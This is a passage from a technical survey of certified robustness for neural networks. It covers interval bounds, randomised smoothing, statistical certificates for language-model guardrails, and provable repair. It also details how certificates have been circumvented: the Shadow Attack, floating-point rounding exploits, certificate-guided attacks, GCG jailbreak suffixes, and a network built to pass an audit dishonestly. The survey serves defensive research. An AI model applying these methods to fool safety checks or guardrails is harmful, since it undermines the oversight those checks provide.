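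The two defences without misleading gradients both used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The stronger one kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the level its developers claimed, but a better attack might. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A gradient search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make the network misread a particular eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limits on changes to the image found a version that the network read as a two.

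### Bounding every picture in a region

Interval bound propagation, the method Gowal and colleagues studied, replaces the picture with a box containing every version in which no pixel differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Each pixel becomes an interval with a midpoint and a half-width. If a layer computes $Wz + b$, it turns midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$ into

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

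where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. Between layers, a typical network replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method does the same to both ends of each interval. At the end, it compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, no picture in the box can fool the network. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

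Suppose a picture has two pixels, $(0.6, 0.2)$, and the scores for the two classes are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first class wins. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each score can move by at most 0.1. The first score is at least 0.7 and the second at most 0.5, which certifies the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the intervals run from 0.56 to 1.04 and from 0.16 to 0.64. They overlap, so the method can't certify the answer.

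But no adversarial example exists at that size. The difference between the scores is $2x_2$, which is positive whenever $x_2$ is. The true limit is therefore 0.2, but the method certifies only changes below 0.1. It combines the lowest value of one score with the highest value of the other, and these can't occur together because the first requires a dark $x_1$ and the second a bright one. In a deep network, the looseness of such bounds can build up from layer to layer.

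*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses a tighter bound that keeps track of how the numbers depend on one another. It approximates only the units that could be either on or off. If the input to such a unit lies between $-1$ and $1$, the true output for an input of 0 is 0, but the approximation allows anything up to 0.5. The resulting set contains every output the real network can produce, and some that it can't. If no output in this set changes the answer, no permitted change to the picture does either. The two-pixel example has no uncertain units, so the method finds the true limit of 0.2.

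Finding the worst point in this larger set means solving a linear program, which would be too slow to do for every picture. Wong and Kolter show that one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound on the solution. This bound is fast enough to compute during training, so the network can learn weights that are easy to certify.

Proven limits on error rates fell rapidly for MNIST, the standard test collection of handwritten digits. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could push its network's error rate above 35%, but the method worked only for networks with one hidden layer. For the same size of change, Wong and Kolter proved a limit of 5.8% for a convolutional network, and Gowal and colleagues later reached 2.23%. Gowal and colleagues trained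 their network with the loose interval bound, raising $\varepsilon$ slowly from 0, then checked the finished network with an exact solver. They counted any picture the solver could not settle as an error.

Photographs were much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the verified error of Gowal and colleagues' network was 67.96%, so the network was certified to classify only about a third of the pictures correctly. They also trained a network on downscaled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its verified error was 93.87% for changes of up to 1/255, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

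These bounds are usually loose for networks that weren't trained to satisfy them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents a tighter bound for such networks and obtains useful guarantees for three of them. A released image generator isn't trained for certification either, and it is vastly larger. Cullen and colleagues describe the time and memory that bound propagation needs as infeasible for complex architectures. A closed-form edit to one matrix does not make the remaining layers easier to bound.

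### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. If the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class gets more than $p_B$, the answer can't change within the radius

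$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) \approx -1.28$, so the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

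The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the noisy copies vote for the first. An attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the attacker gains most if a flat boundary separates the two classes at right angles to the move. After a move of length $d$, the first class then keeps a share of

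$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves it with 61%, and a move of 0.64 leaves it with half. For any real classifier with the same votes, the share is at least this large. The radius is also the best possible from the votes alone, because for any longer move there is a classifier with the same original votes whose answer changes.

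Nobody can compute the exact shares for a neural network, so in practice they come from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and calculated a lower limit for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this limit is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. (Their summary table lists a result at radius 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$. This exceeds the maximum of about 1.9 for that noise level, so the figure probably belongs to $\sigma = 1$.)

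### The cost of a certified radius

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a radius of at least a given size. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 1.0, they certified 37% with a noisier classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 57%. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

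These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value changes by about a third of a level.

Certifying one ImageNet picture by vote took 110 seconds on a graphics card in 2019. Predicting its class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to decide the class for 12% of pictures.

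Newer systems often use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each picture. On ImageNet, it used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate, with a denoiser of 552 million parameters and a classifier of 305 million. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's imperfect output. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at radius 0.75 and 3.8% at radius 1.00, and the resulting accuracies were the highest at those radii in the paper's comparison.

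*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its tables. Certification is also nearly ten times faster. However, the method's radius limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it covers a much smaller region than a Euclidean radius with the same number. The method also calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each picture, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

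### What the radius means in use

A certified radius shows that the answer stays the same within it, but not that the answer is right. Wong and Kolter point out that a network can pass their test and still predict the wrong class. Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only correct answers, but that requires labels, which a test set has and a deployed classifier doesn't. Cullen and colleagues add that a picture may already be an adversarial example when it arrives, and that the wrong answer can then be certified. A radius therefore doesn't help a deployed system tell clean pictures from altered ones.

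Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function that produces the votes, so in principle it could apply to an edited image generator. Each vote would come from adding noise to a prompt's embeddings, generating an image and checking it for a golf ball. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes were for "no golf ball", changing the embeddings by a distance of less than 0.64 could not reverse the majority. The guarantee would cover finished images, including those from embeddings that nobody had listed.

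The guarantee would also be weak and slow to compute. The theorem applies only to the majority vote, so at a distance just below 0.64 almost half of the images could still show a golf ball. The guarantee would hold only if the deployed model added the same noise to every prompt. If each image took one second, 100,000 votes for a single prompt would take nearly 28 hours.

### Certificates from random prompts

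Statistical certificates for language models limit how often a system fails on randomly drawn prompts. The limit of about 1% after 300 independent prompts without a failure comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a rate of 1%, that is about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make the result even less likely. In general, the limit after $n$ prompts without a failure is

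$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.05. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula when all their noisy copies agree. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The calculation covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those tested. In Pham and colleagues' UCE results, the ordinary name produced one golf ball in 500 images, so the rate for that prompt is at most about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Their learned embedding reached 18.6%. Both figures can be correct, because the attacker didn't draw the embedding from the distribution of ordinary prompts.

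*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this kind of bound to a system that checks a language model's answer as the model writes it. A second model, called a guardrail, scores each claim. If the score indicates a problem, the system deletes the claim and generates another. The risk of a finished answer is one minus the guardrail's probability that it is safe. Kang and colleagues use two standard inequalities to calculate upper limits from the average risk on a calibration sample, and keep the smaller one. With 300 prompts and an average risk of zero, their formula gives the same limit of about 1%.

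Kang and colleagues state the theorem as if it limited the risk of each answer, but the proof concerns the average risk. An average risk of 1% is compatible with one answer in a hundred having a risk of 100%. The same guardrail both steers the writing and scores the result. If it consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, those answers lower the certified risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guardrail, and that new kinds of prompts after deployment may invalidate it.

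Their tests included attacks in which they added GCG suffixes, strings of text found by automated search, to requests from two public collections. In every configuration they certified for a risk of at most 10%, the measured average stayed below that limit. But they optimised the suffixes against the language model alone. An attacker who searched for prompts that defeat the model and guardrail together would draw prompts from a different distribution.

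A second theorem in the paper is wrong. It states that deleting and rewriting claims gives the same distribution of answers as generating complete answers and keeping only the safe ones. Suppose a model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and both are safe. The next claim is always safe after A but safe only 10% of the time after B. Among complete safe answers, about 9% open with B. The claim-by-claim system accepts B before it reaches the second claim, then rewrites only that claim until it is safe, so half of its answers open with B. This error doesn't affect the risk bound, which comes from measuring the system's actual output.

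### Certifying the model that judges the answers

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* gives an upper bound on a guardrail's error rate on labelled pairs of prompts and answers. The developer adapts and certifies the guardrail on the same examples. The simple calculation for 300 prompts would be invalid in this case, because the developer may have chosen a guardrail that happens to do well on those examples.

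A PAC-Bayes bound corrects for this choice by loosening the limit on the error rate as the adaptation becomes more complex. Suppose an 80-bit file describes the change to the judge, so there are at most $2^{80}$ possible judges. A judge with error rate $p$ gets all 300 examples right with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, so the chance that at least one judge with that error rate or higher does so is at most $2^{80}(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% limits the error rate to about 18%, compared with 1% for a judge fixed in advance. With 300,000 examples, the limit would be about 0.02%. The paper's bound also allows for mistakes on the examples, but it has the same trade-off between description length and number of examples.

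The paper therefore compresses the adaptation as far as possible. For one guardrail with 8 billion parameters, sharing a single scaling number across all layers cut the adaptation's description from 576 bits to 80. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 examples, and its certified error limit was 100%. Across five guardrails, the compressed versions had certified error limits of 16.9% to 22.6%, but their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

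Even the best of these bounds allows one mistake in six, counting blocked safe answers and approved harmful ones together. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of just 5%. A developer who cares about missed harmful answers would need a separate bound for them.

The developer would need to recalculate the certificate if the prompts, the model under supervision, its system prompt or its sampling settings changed. A closed-form edit to that model changes the answers the judge receives, so it would require a new certificate even if the edit satisfied its equations exactly.

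## How certified classifiers were circumvented

Since 2020, researchers have found several ways around certified classifiers without disproving the theorems behind the certificates. Some attacks exploit rounding in the implementation, where the theorem assumes exact numbers. Others exploit differences between the property the theorem covers and the one people wanted.

### Certified wrong answers

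A certified radius covers small changes to one picture, so an attacker can make a bigger change. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) did this with the Shadow Attack, which searches for a picture that still looks natural but that the classifier both misclassifies and certifies.

A change can be large in Euclidean distance and still be hard to see. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Raising each by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels, moves the picture by $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$. The average certified radius of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures in Ghiasi and colleagues' tests was below 0.8.

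The attack maximises a score that rises with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, minus three penalties. The first limits the overall change in each colour channel. The second keeps the change smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The third penalises unequal changes to red, green and blue, so pixels become lighter or darker instead of changing hue. The attack does not directly limit the Euclidean length of the change.

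Randomised smoothing gives a strong certificate only when most noisy copies of a picture get the same label, so the attack on it averages its score over 400 noisy copies while it searches. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for every wrong class and kept the best result, except on ImageNet, where they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save time. The attack succeeded on every picture for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version, which changed all three colour channels equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The average certified radii were as follows.

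| Pictures | Noise $\sigma$ | Unaltered | After the Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels on attacked pictures had larger radii than the labels on unaltered pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, and barely. Searching over all the wrong classes might have raised the ImageNet radii for attacked pictures. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled a black swan a hook, with a large radius. Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples did not help much. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius was still larger for attacked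 pictures (0.65) than for unaltered ones (0.60).

The attack also worked against CROWN-IBP, which trains a network with interval bounds and certifies changes of limited size to each pixel. With a limit of 8/255, the average over eight large networks was a certified wrong answer for 32.7% of attacked pictures and a certified right answer for 28.8% of unaltered ones. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were 50.2% and 46.1%. (The paper's text mentions a success rate of roughly 15% for the smaller limit, but its table implies about half.)

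The theorem still held, since no permitted change to the altered swan would have changed its "hook" label, and the certificate for the original swan didn't cover a picture so far away. The specification was too narrow, because users want protection from any change a person would overlook, and many such changes lie outside the small ball that a certificate covers. It is harder to judge how noticeable these particular changes are, since the evidence consists of sample pictures.

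### A different digit inside the region

An attacker can also change what the picture shows while staying inside the certified region. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on handwritten digits, for which certified defences allow unusually large changes. One defence from 2019 was proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. If the limit were 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey square.

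Tramèr and colleagues used an automated method to alter 100 test digits. For each one, it slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, chose the image closest to the test digit, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of its labels agreed on a different digit. By this standard, the automated method changed 37% of its digits and the manual method 88%.

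The certified network behaved as its proof required, giving the original label for 96% of the 100 automated images. But it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The handmade images show that the 87% figure does not guarantee correct answers, since that figure was supposed to hold for the worst permitted change to each digit. They don't show how the network would perform on typical altered digits, because their maker was trying to change the digit.

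Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct", but the specification was based on the false assumption that changing each pixel by up to 0.4 never turns one digit into another.

Robust training made this problem worse. On the automated images that human viewers saw as a different digit, an undefended network agreed with the viewers 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the standard test digits are so clean and well centred that crude features are enough to identify them. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an eight in this collection and survives large changes to the image. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

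A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, so giving each new picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would always be correct.

For photographs, certified radii are mostly still too small for this to matter. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which took a change of Euclidean length 19, far larger than any radius Cohen and colleagues certified. However, replacing a smaller object would take a smaller change.

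A region-based certificate for concept erasure would face the same conflict. In the two-dimensional golf-ball example, "tennis ball" is 0.1 away from "golf ball". An edit that gave the anchor's output for every embedding within 0.2 of "golf ball" would satisfy its certificate but would also erase "tennis ball".

### Rounding errors

The theorems are about real numbers, but computers usually keep about 7 or 16 significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With 16 digits, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{16}$ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier and the network it checks may therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same picture.

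Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample in every case. They dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image that the network came closest to classifying differently, and made random changes of about $10^{-7}$ to it until the network's answer changed.

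The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 pictures from each of two collections, each tried on five standard implementations of the same network. On CIFAR-10, it worked for 25 of the 32 pictures with a fast convolution routine that rounds less accurately, but for only 6 with another routine on the same kind of graphics card. So a certificate could be right for one software library and wrong for another, even with identical weights.

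Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, a verifier that sometimes fails to certify a robust picture, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so the attack had nothing to exploit. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a network whose answer depended on whether one unit exceeded $10^{-7}$. The unit stayed at zero for every permitted picture in exact arithmetic, but rounding pushed it over the threshold. Such a network is a realistic risk if a developer submits it to someone else for certification.

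Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations around test pictures that they hadn't dimmed. They moved a picture towards the nearest point where the classifier's answer changed, stopped at the certified radius, and tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 altered the classifier's answer. Their success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

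| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | About 50 |
| Linear digit classifiers, highest of 45 | Exact formula | 23.24 |
| Network with one hidden unit | The verifier β-CROWN | 2.6 |
| Ordinary network with 100 hidden units | Mixed-integer solver | 15.83 |
| Same size, but only positive hidden weights | Mixed-integer solver | 60.76 |

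These figures measure the length of each change with ordinary computer arithmetic, which can make the change look slightly shorter than it is. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the length, the success rate fell to about 5% for random linear classifiers and to at most 0.16% for the digit classifiers. Most of the successful attacks on linear classifiers may therefore lie just outside the true radius. Jin and colleagues didn't repeat the stricter test on the neural networks.

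Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not always enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier, with inputs in the billions, whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The true radius must lie in the final range, so the lower end of that range is safe to report. With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers dropped to 0%.

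The same remedy is harder to apply to a deep network because the bounds must also cover rounding in the software that runs it. Jia and Rinard discuss exact solvers, which would be slow and require an equally exact network. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding errors are too small to change any result.

### Noise that leaves a trace

Rounding also affects randomised smoothing. Jin and colleagues reported success rates of up to 21.11% against it, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the attack. They point out that a smoothed classifier estimates its answer from a majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of a picture. If an attacker tries 1,000 variants of the picture and accepts any change in the majority vote, some close votes will flip by chance. Jin and colleagues'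 results fit this explanation. At the same noise level, the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 copies per picture to 4.79% with 10,000.

Voráček and Hein then found a clearer failure. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise to 0 can produce 1.23. Getting 1.23 from 210 would take noise of $-208.77$, which the computer stores as $-209$, so the sum is 1 instead of 1.23. A classifier can therefore check whether a noisy value could have started at 210.

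Their example applies this check to a pixel value of 210/255, with $\sigma = 0.5$. Nearly every noisy copy passes, which gives a certified radius of 1.26. But at 0, which is within that radius at a distance of 0.82, only 46% of the copies pass, so the majority answer is different. The smoothing theorem relies on the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby pictures overlapping. After rounding, the clouds around two pictures with thousands of pixels may hardly overlap, and one can then infer almost nothing about one picture from the votes at the other.

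Using the same check, Voráček and Hein built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into two classes, although each picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company with a leaked test set could pass an audit this way while using an ordinary network for all other pictures.

Their remedy rounds the noisy copies to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly, using random integers. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius shrinks to 0.6, which is too small to reach 0. Certified accuracy barely changed for the ordinary networks they tested, so they found no sign that rounding errors had inflated those networks' certificates. Running time also barely changed, rising from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture if all pictures share the same noise.

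Verifiers that analyse the network directly have proved harder to fix. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that a correct bound on a network's exact output may not cover the deployed network's output, because the hardware can change the order and precision of operations. They built networks that detect these changes and behave differently once deployed, and these networks fooled every verifier tested. They also argue that guaranteeing the deployed network's behaviour takes much more computation.

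*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses Dafny, a tool that checks proofs about programs, to rule out rounding faults in the certifier's function that issues certificates, though some other floating-point problems remain. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses the gap between robustness proofs and floating-point arithmetic.

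Rounding can also invalidate the guarantees of exact closed-form edits. In the three-dimensional example for Double Projections, the edit multiplies the first coordinate by zero, so no embedding can restore the erased output. If rounding left 0.0001 in place of that zero, the vector $(6000, 0.8, 0)$ would restore it. A text encoder would be unlikely to produce that vector, but the theorem that no embedding can restore the output would be false for the stored weights.

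### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

A correct certificate can also help an attacker, because it marks a region where the classifier's answer can't change, so the attacker can skip it. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this in its Certification Aware Attack. Starting from the original picture, the attack follows the gradient but jumps past the edge of the certified region. It repeats this at each new point until the answer changes.

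The attack then uses the certificate of the wrong answer to make the change smaller. Suppose the original input is at 0, the answer changes at 1, and each certificate covers 80% of the distance to that boundary. If the search overshoots to 1.5, the certified radius there is 0.4, so it can step back to 1.1 and the answer is guaranteed to stay wrong. The radius at 1.1 is 0.08, which allows another step to 1.02.

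According to the abstract, the attack produces minimal adversarial examples "74% more often than comparable attacks" and reduces their median size by more than 10%. The detailed results compare it with up to four other attacks on smoothed classifiers for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at two noise levels. It found the smallest change for 63% to 97% of the pictures it could attack, depending on the setting. (The text gives 54% for the hardest ImageNet setting, but the table gives 63%.) The median change was smaller than the next best attack's by 11% for digits, 12% for CIFAR-10 and 52% for ImageNet.

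The ImageNet comparison is less favourable to the new attack than it looks. The new attack succeeded on 63% and 52% of pictures at the two noise levels, while projected gradient descent, a standard attack, succeeded on 82% and 91%. The medians include only successful attacks, so they cover different pictures for each method, and the new attack may have succeeded only on the easier ones.

No certificate failed in these experiments. Even the median change that came closest to the certified radius was 56% larger than it. The weakness comes from releasing the certificates, and Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise developers to keep them secret. They add that the vote shares must also stay secret, because anyone who knows them and the noise level can calculate the radius. Developers can keep this information secret for a hosted classifier, but anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates.

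Cullen, Liu and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can reduce security. Their experiments show that an attacker gains from seeing the certificates. But every attack they compared targets a certified classifier, so the results don't show that a classifier with public certificates is easier to attack than one with no certified defence.

### Clean and attacked inputs

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers have described certificates misleadingly, often presenting a radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. Strictly, the radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If the original input is already adversarial, that different label may be the correct one.

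Cullen and colleagues conclude from this that a certificate gives no intrinsic information about whether somebody has attacked the input, and that the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate. The premise is correct, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Suppose that 60% of clean pictures and 10% of attacked ones get a certificate. If half of all incoming pictures are attacked, a picture with a certificate is clean with probability of about 86%, so the certificate would be useful evidence, though not proof.

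An attacker can also optimise for the certificate. On CIFAR-10, pictures altered by the Shadow Attack had larger average certified radii than clean ones, so trusting large radii would have favoured the attacker. On ImageNet with more noise, the attacked pictures had smaller average radii, but the radii of the two groups overlapped heavily.

Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate for one measure of distance may guarantee much less protection under another. If an attacker may change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against changes of up to about 2.3 brightness levels per value, whereas Gowal and colleagues' tests allowed changes of up to 8.

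Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and lead some to neglect other protections. They offer no measurements of how users react, so this remains a prediction. They also call for shared, carefully audited code, modelled on the OpenDP project for data privacy, which would directly address some of the arithmetic failures.

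They concede that a classifier's answer will not change if an attacker stays within the certified distance, and this reply deserves more weight than they give it. Heuristic defences have often failed even that test, including most of those that Athalye and colleagues examined. By contrast, the Shadow Attack, the altered digits and the Certification Aware Attack never changed a classifier's answer inside a certified region. The violations that did occur depended on rounding, and sound arithmetic removed them where researchers applied it.

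A classifier also doesn't have to recognise attacked pictures to benefit from certification. Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5. It must therefore classify every altered version of those photographs within that distance correctly, apart from the small chance of a sampling error in each certificate. Its accuracy on the test set thus stays at 49% or more under any such attack.

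This argument assumes that the attacker starts from a clean picture and can change it only slightly. A user who types a prompt into an image generator writes the whole input, so there is no original to stay close to.

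## Provable repair: from listed points to whole regions

Provable repair takes a trained network that breaks a stated rule and changes its weights so that the rule provably holds. Most repairs use a solver to find the new weights, so they are not strictly closed-form edits, but they need no gradient training. The guarantee covers the network's final output, and some methods extend it to every point in a region.

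*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives two repair algorithms. Pointwise repair finds the smallest change to one layer that makes the output satisfy linear inequalities at finitely many inputs. For example, the inequalities can require the score for seven to be higher than every other score. Polytope repair does the same for every point in a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional shape with flat sides.

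### Separating regions from values

Many networks consist of linear layers separated by ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For all inputs that activate the same ReLUs, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, each with its own formula.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network has a single input $x$. For $x$ between 0 and 2, its output is

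$$y = -\max(x, 0) + \max(x-1, 0).$$

The output falls from 0 to $-1$ as $x$ rises to 1. The second unit then switches on and the output stays at $-1$. Doubling the weight of $x$ in the second unit changes the slope beyond the switching point and also moves that point from 1 to 0.5. A weight therefore affects both the values inside the regions and the boundaries between them, which makes finding a repair NP-hard even for one layer and impractical for all but tiny networks.

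Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output using the activation copy's on-off pattern. Before the repair the two copies are identical, so the pair behaves like the original network. The repair changes one layer of the value copy. Because the activation copy stays the same, the boundaries can't move, and for any fixed input the output is linear in the changed weights. A standard linear-programming solver can therefore find the smallest change that meets all the inequalities, or prove that no change to that layer of the value copy meets them.

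Suppose the output should lie between $-1$ and $-0.8$ at $x = 0.5$, and between $-0.2$ and 0 at $x = 1.5$. It is currently $-0.5$ and $-1$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the weight of $x$ in the two units, and $c$ the change to the constant in the second unit. The new outputs are

$$y(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a, \qquad y(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c.$$

Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest repair is $a = 0.6$, $b \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$. It gives $-0.8$ and $-0.2$, exactly at the limits.

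The same weights would fail in an ordinary network, because the second unit would switch on at about 0.47 and the output at 0.5 would be $-0.73$ instead of $-0.8$. The two-copy network keeps the unit off until $x = 1$, but its output then jumps from $-1.6$ to about $-0.47$. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) criticise the design for such jumps and point out that a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the outputs.

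### Checking the corners

Now suppose the output must stay between $-0.8$ and $-0.4$ for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so its values on each segment lie between the values at the two ends. In higher dimensions, if the outputs at all the corners of a linear piece satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so do the outputs everywhere else in that piece. The repair does not move the boundaries between pieces, so a list of corners made beforehand remains correct afterward.

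At $x = 0.5$, the output $-0.5 - 0.5a$ must be at most $-0.4$, so $a$ must be at least $-0.2$. Just to the left of $x = 1$, the output $-1 - a$ must be at least $-0.8$, so $a$ must be at most $-0.2$. The only solution is $a = -0.2$. With no other change, the output is $-0.4$ at 0.5, $-0.8$ on both sides of 1, and $-0.7$ at 1.5. Checking these four corners is enough to verify the bounds for every input from 0.5 to 1.5.

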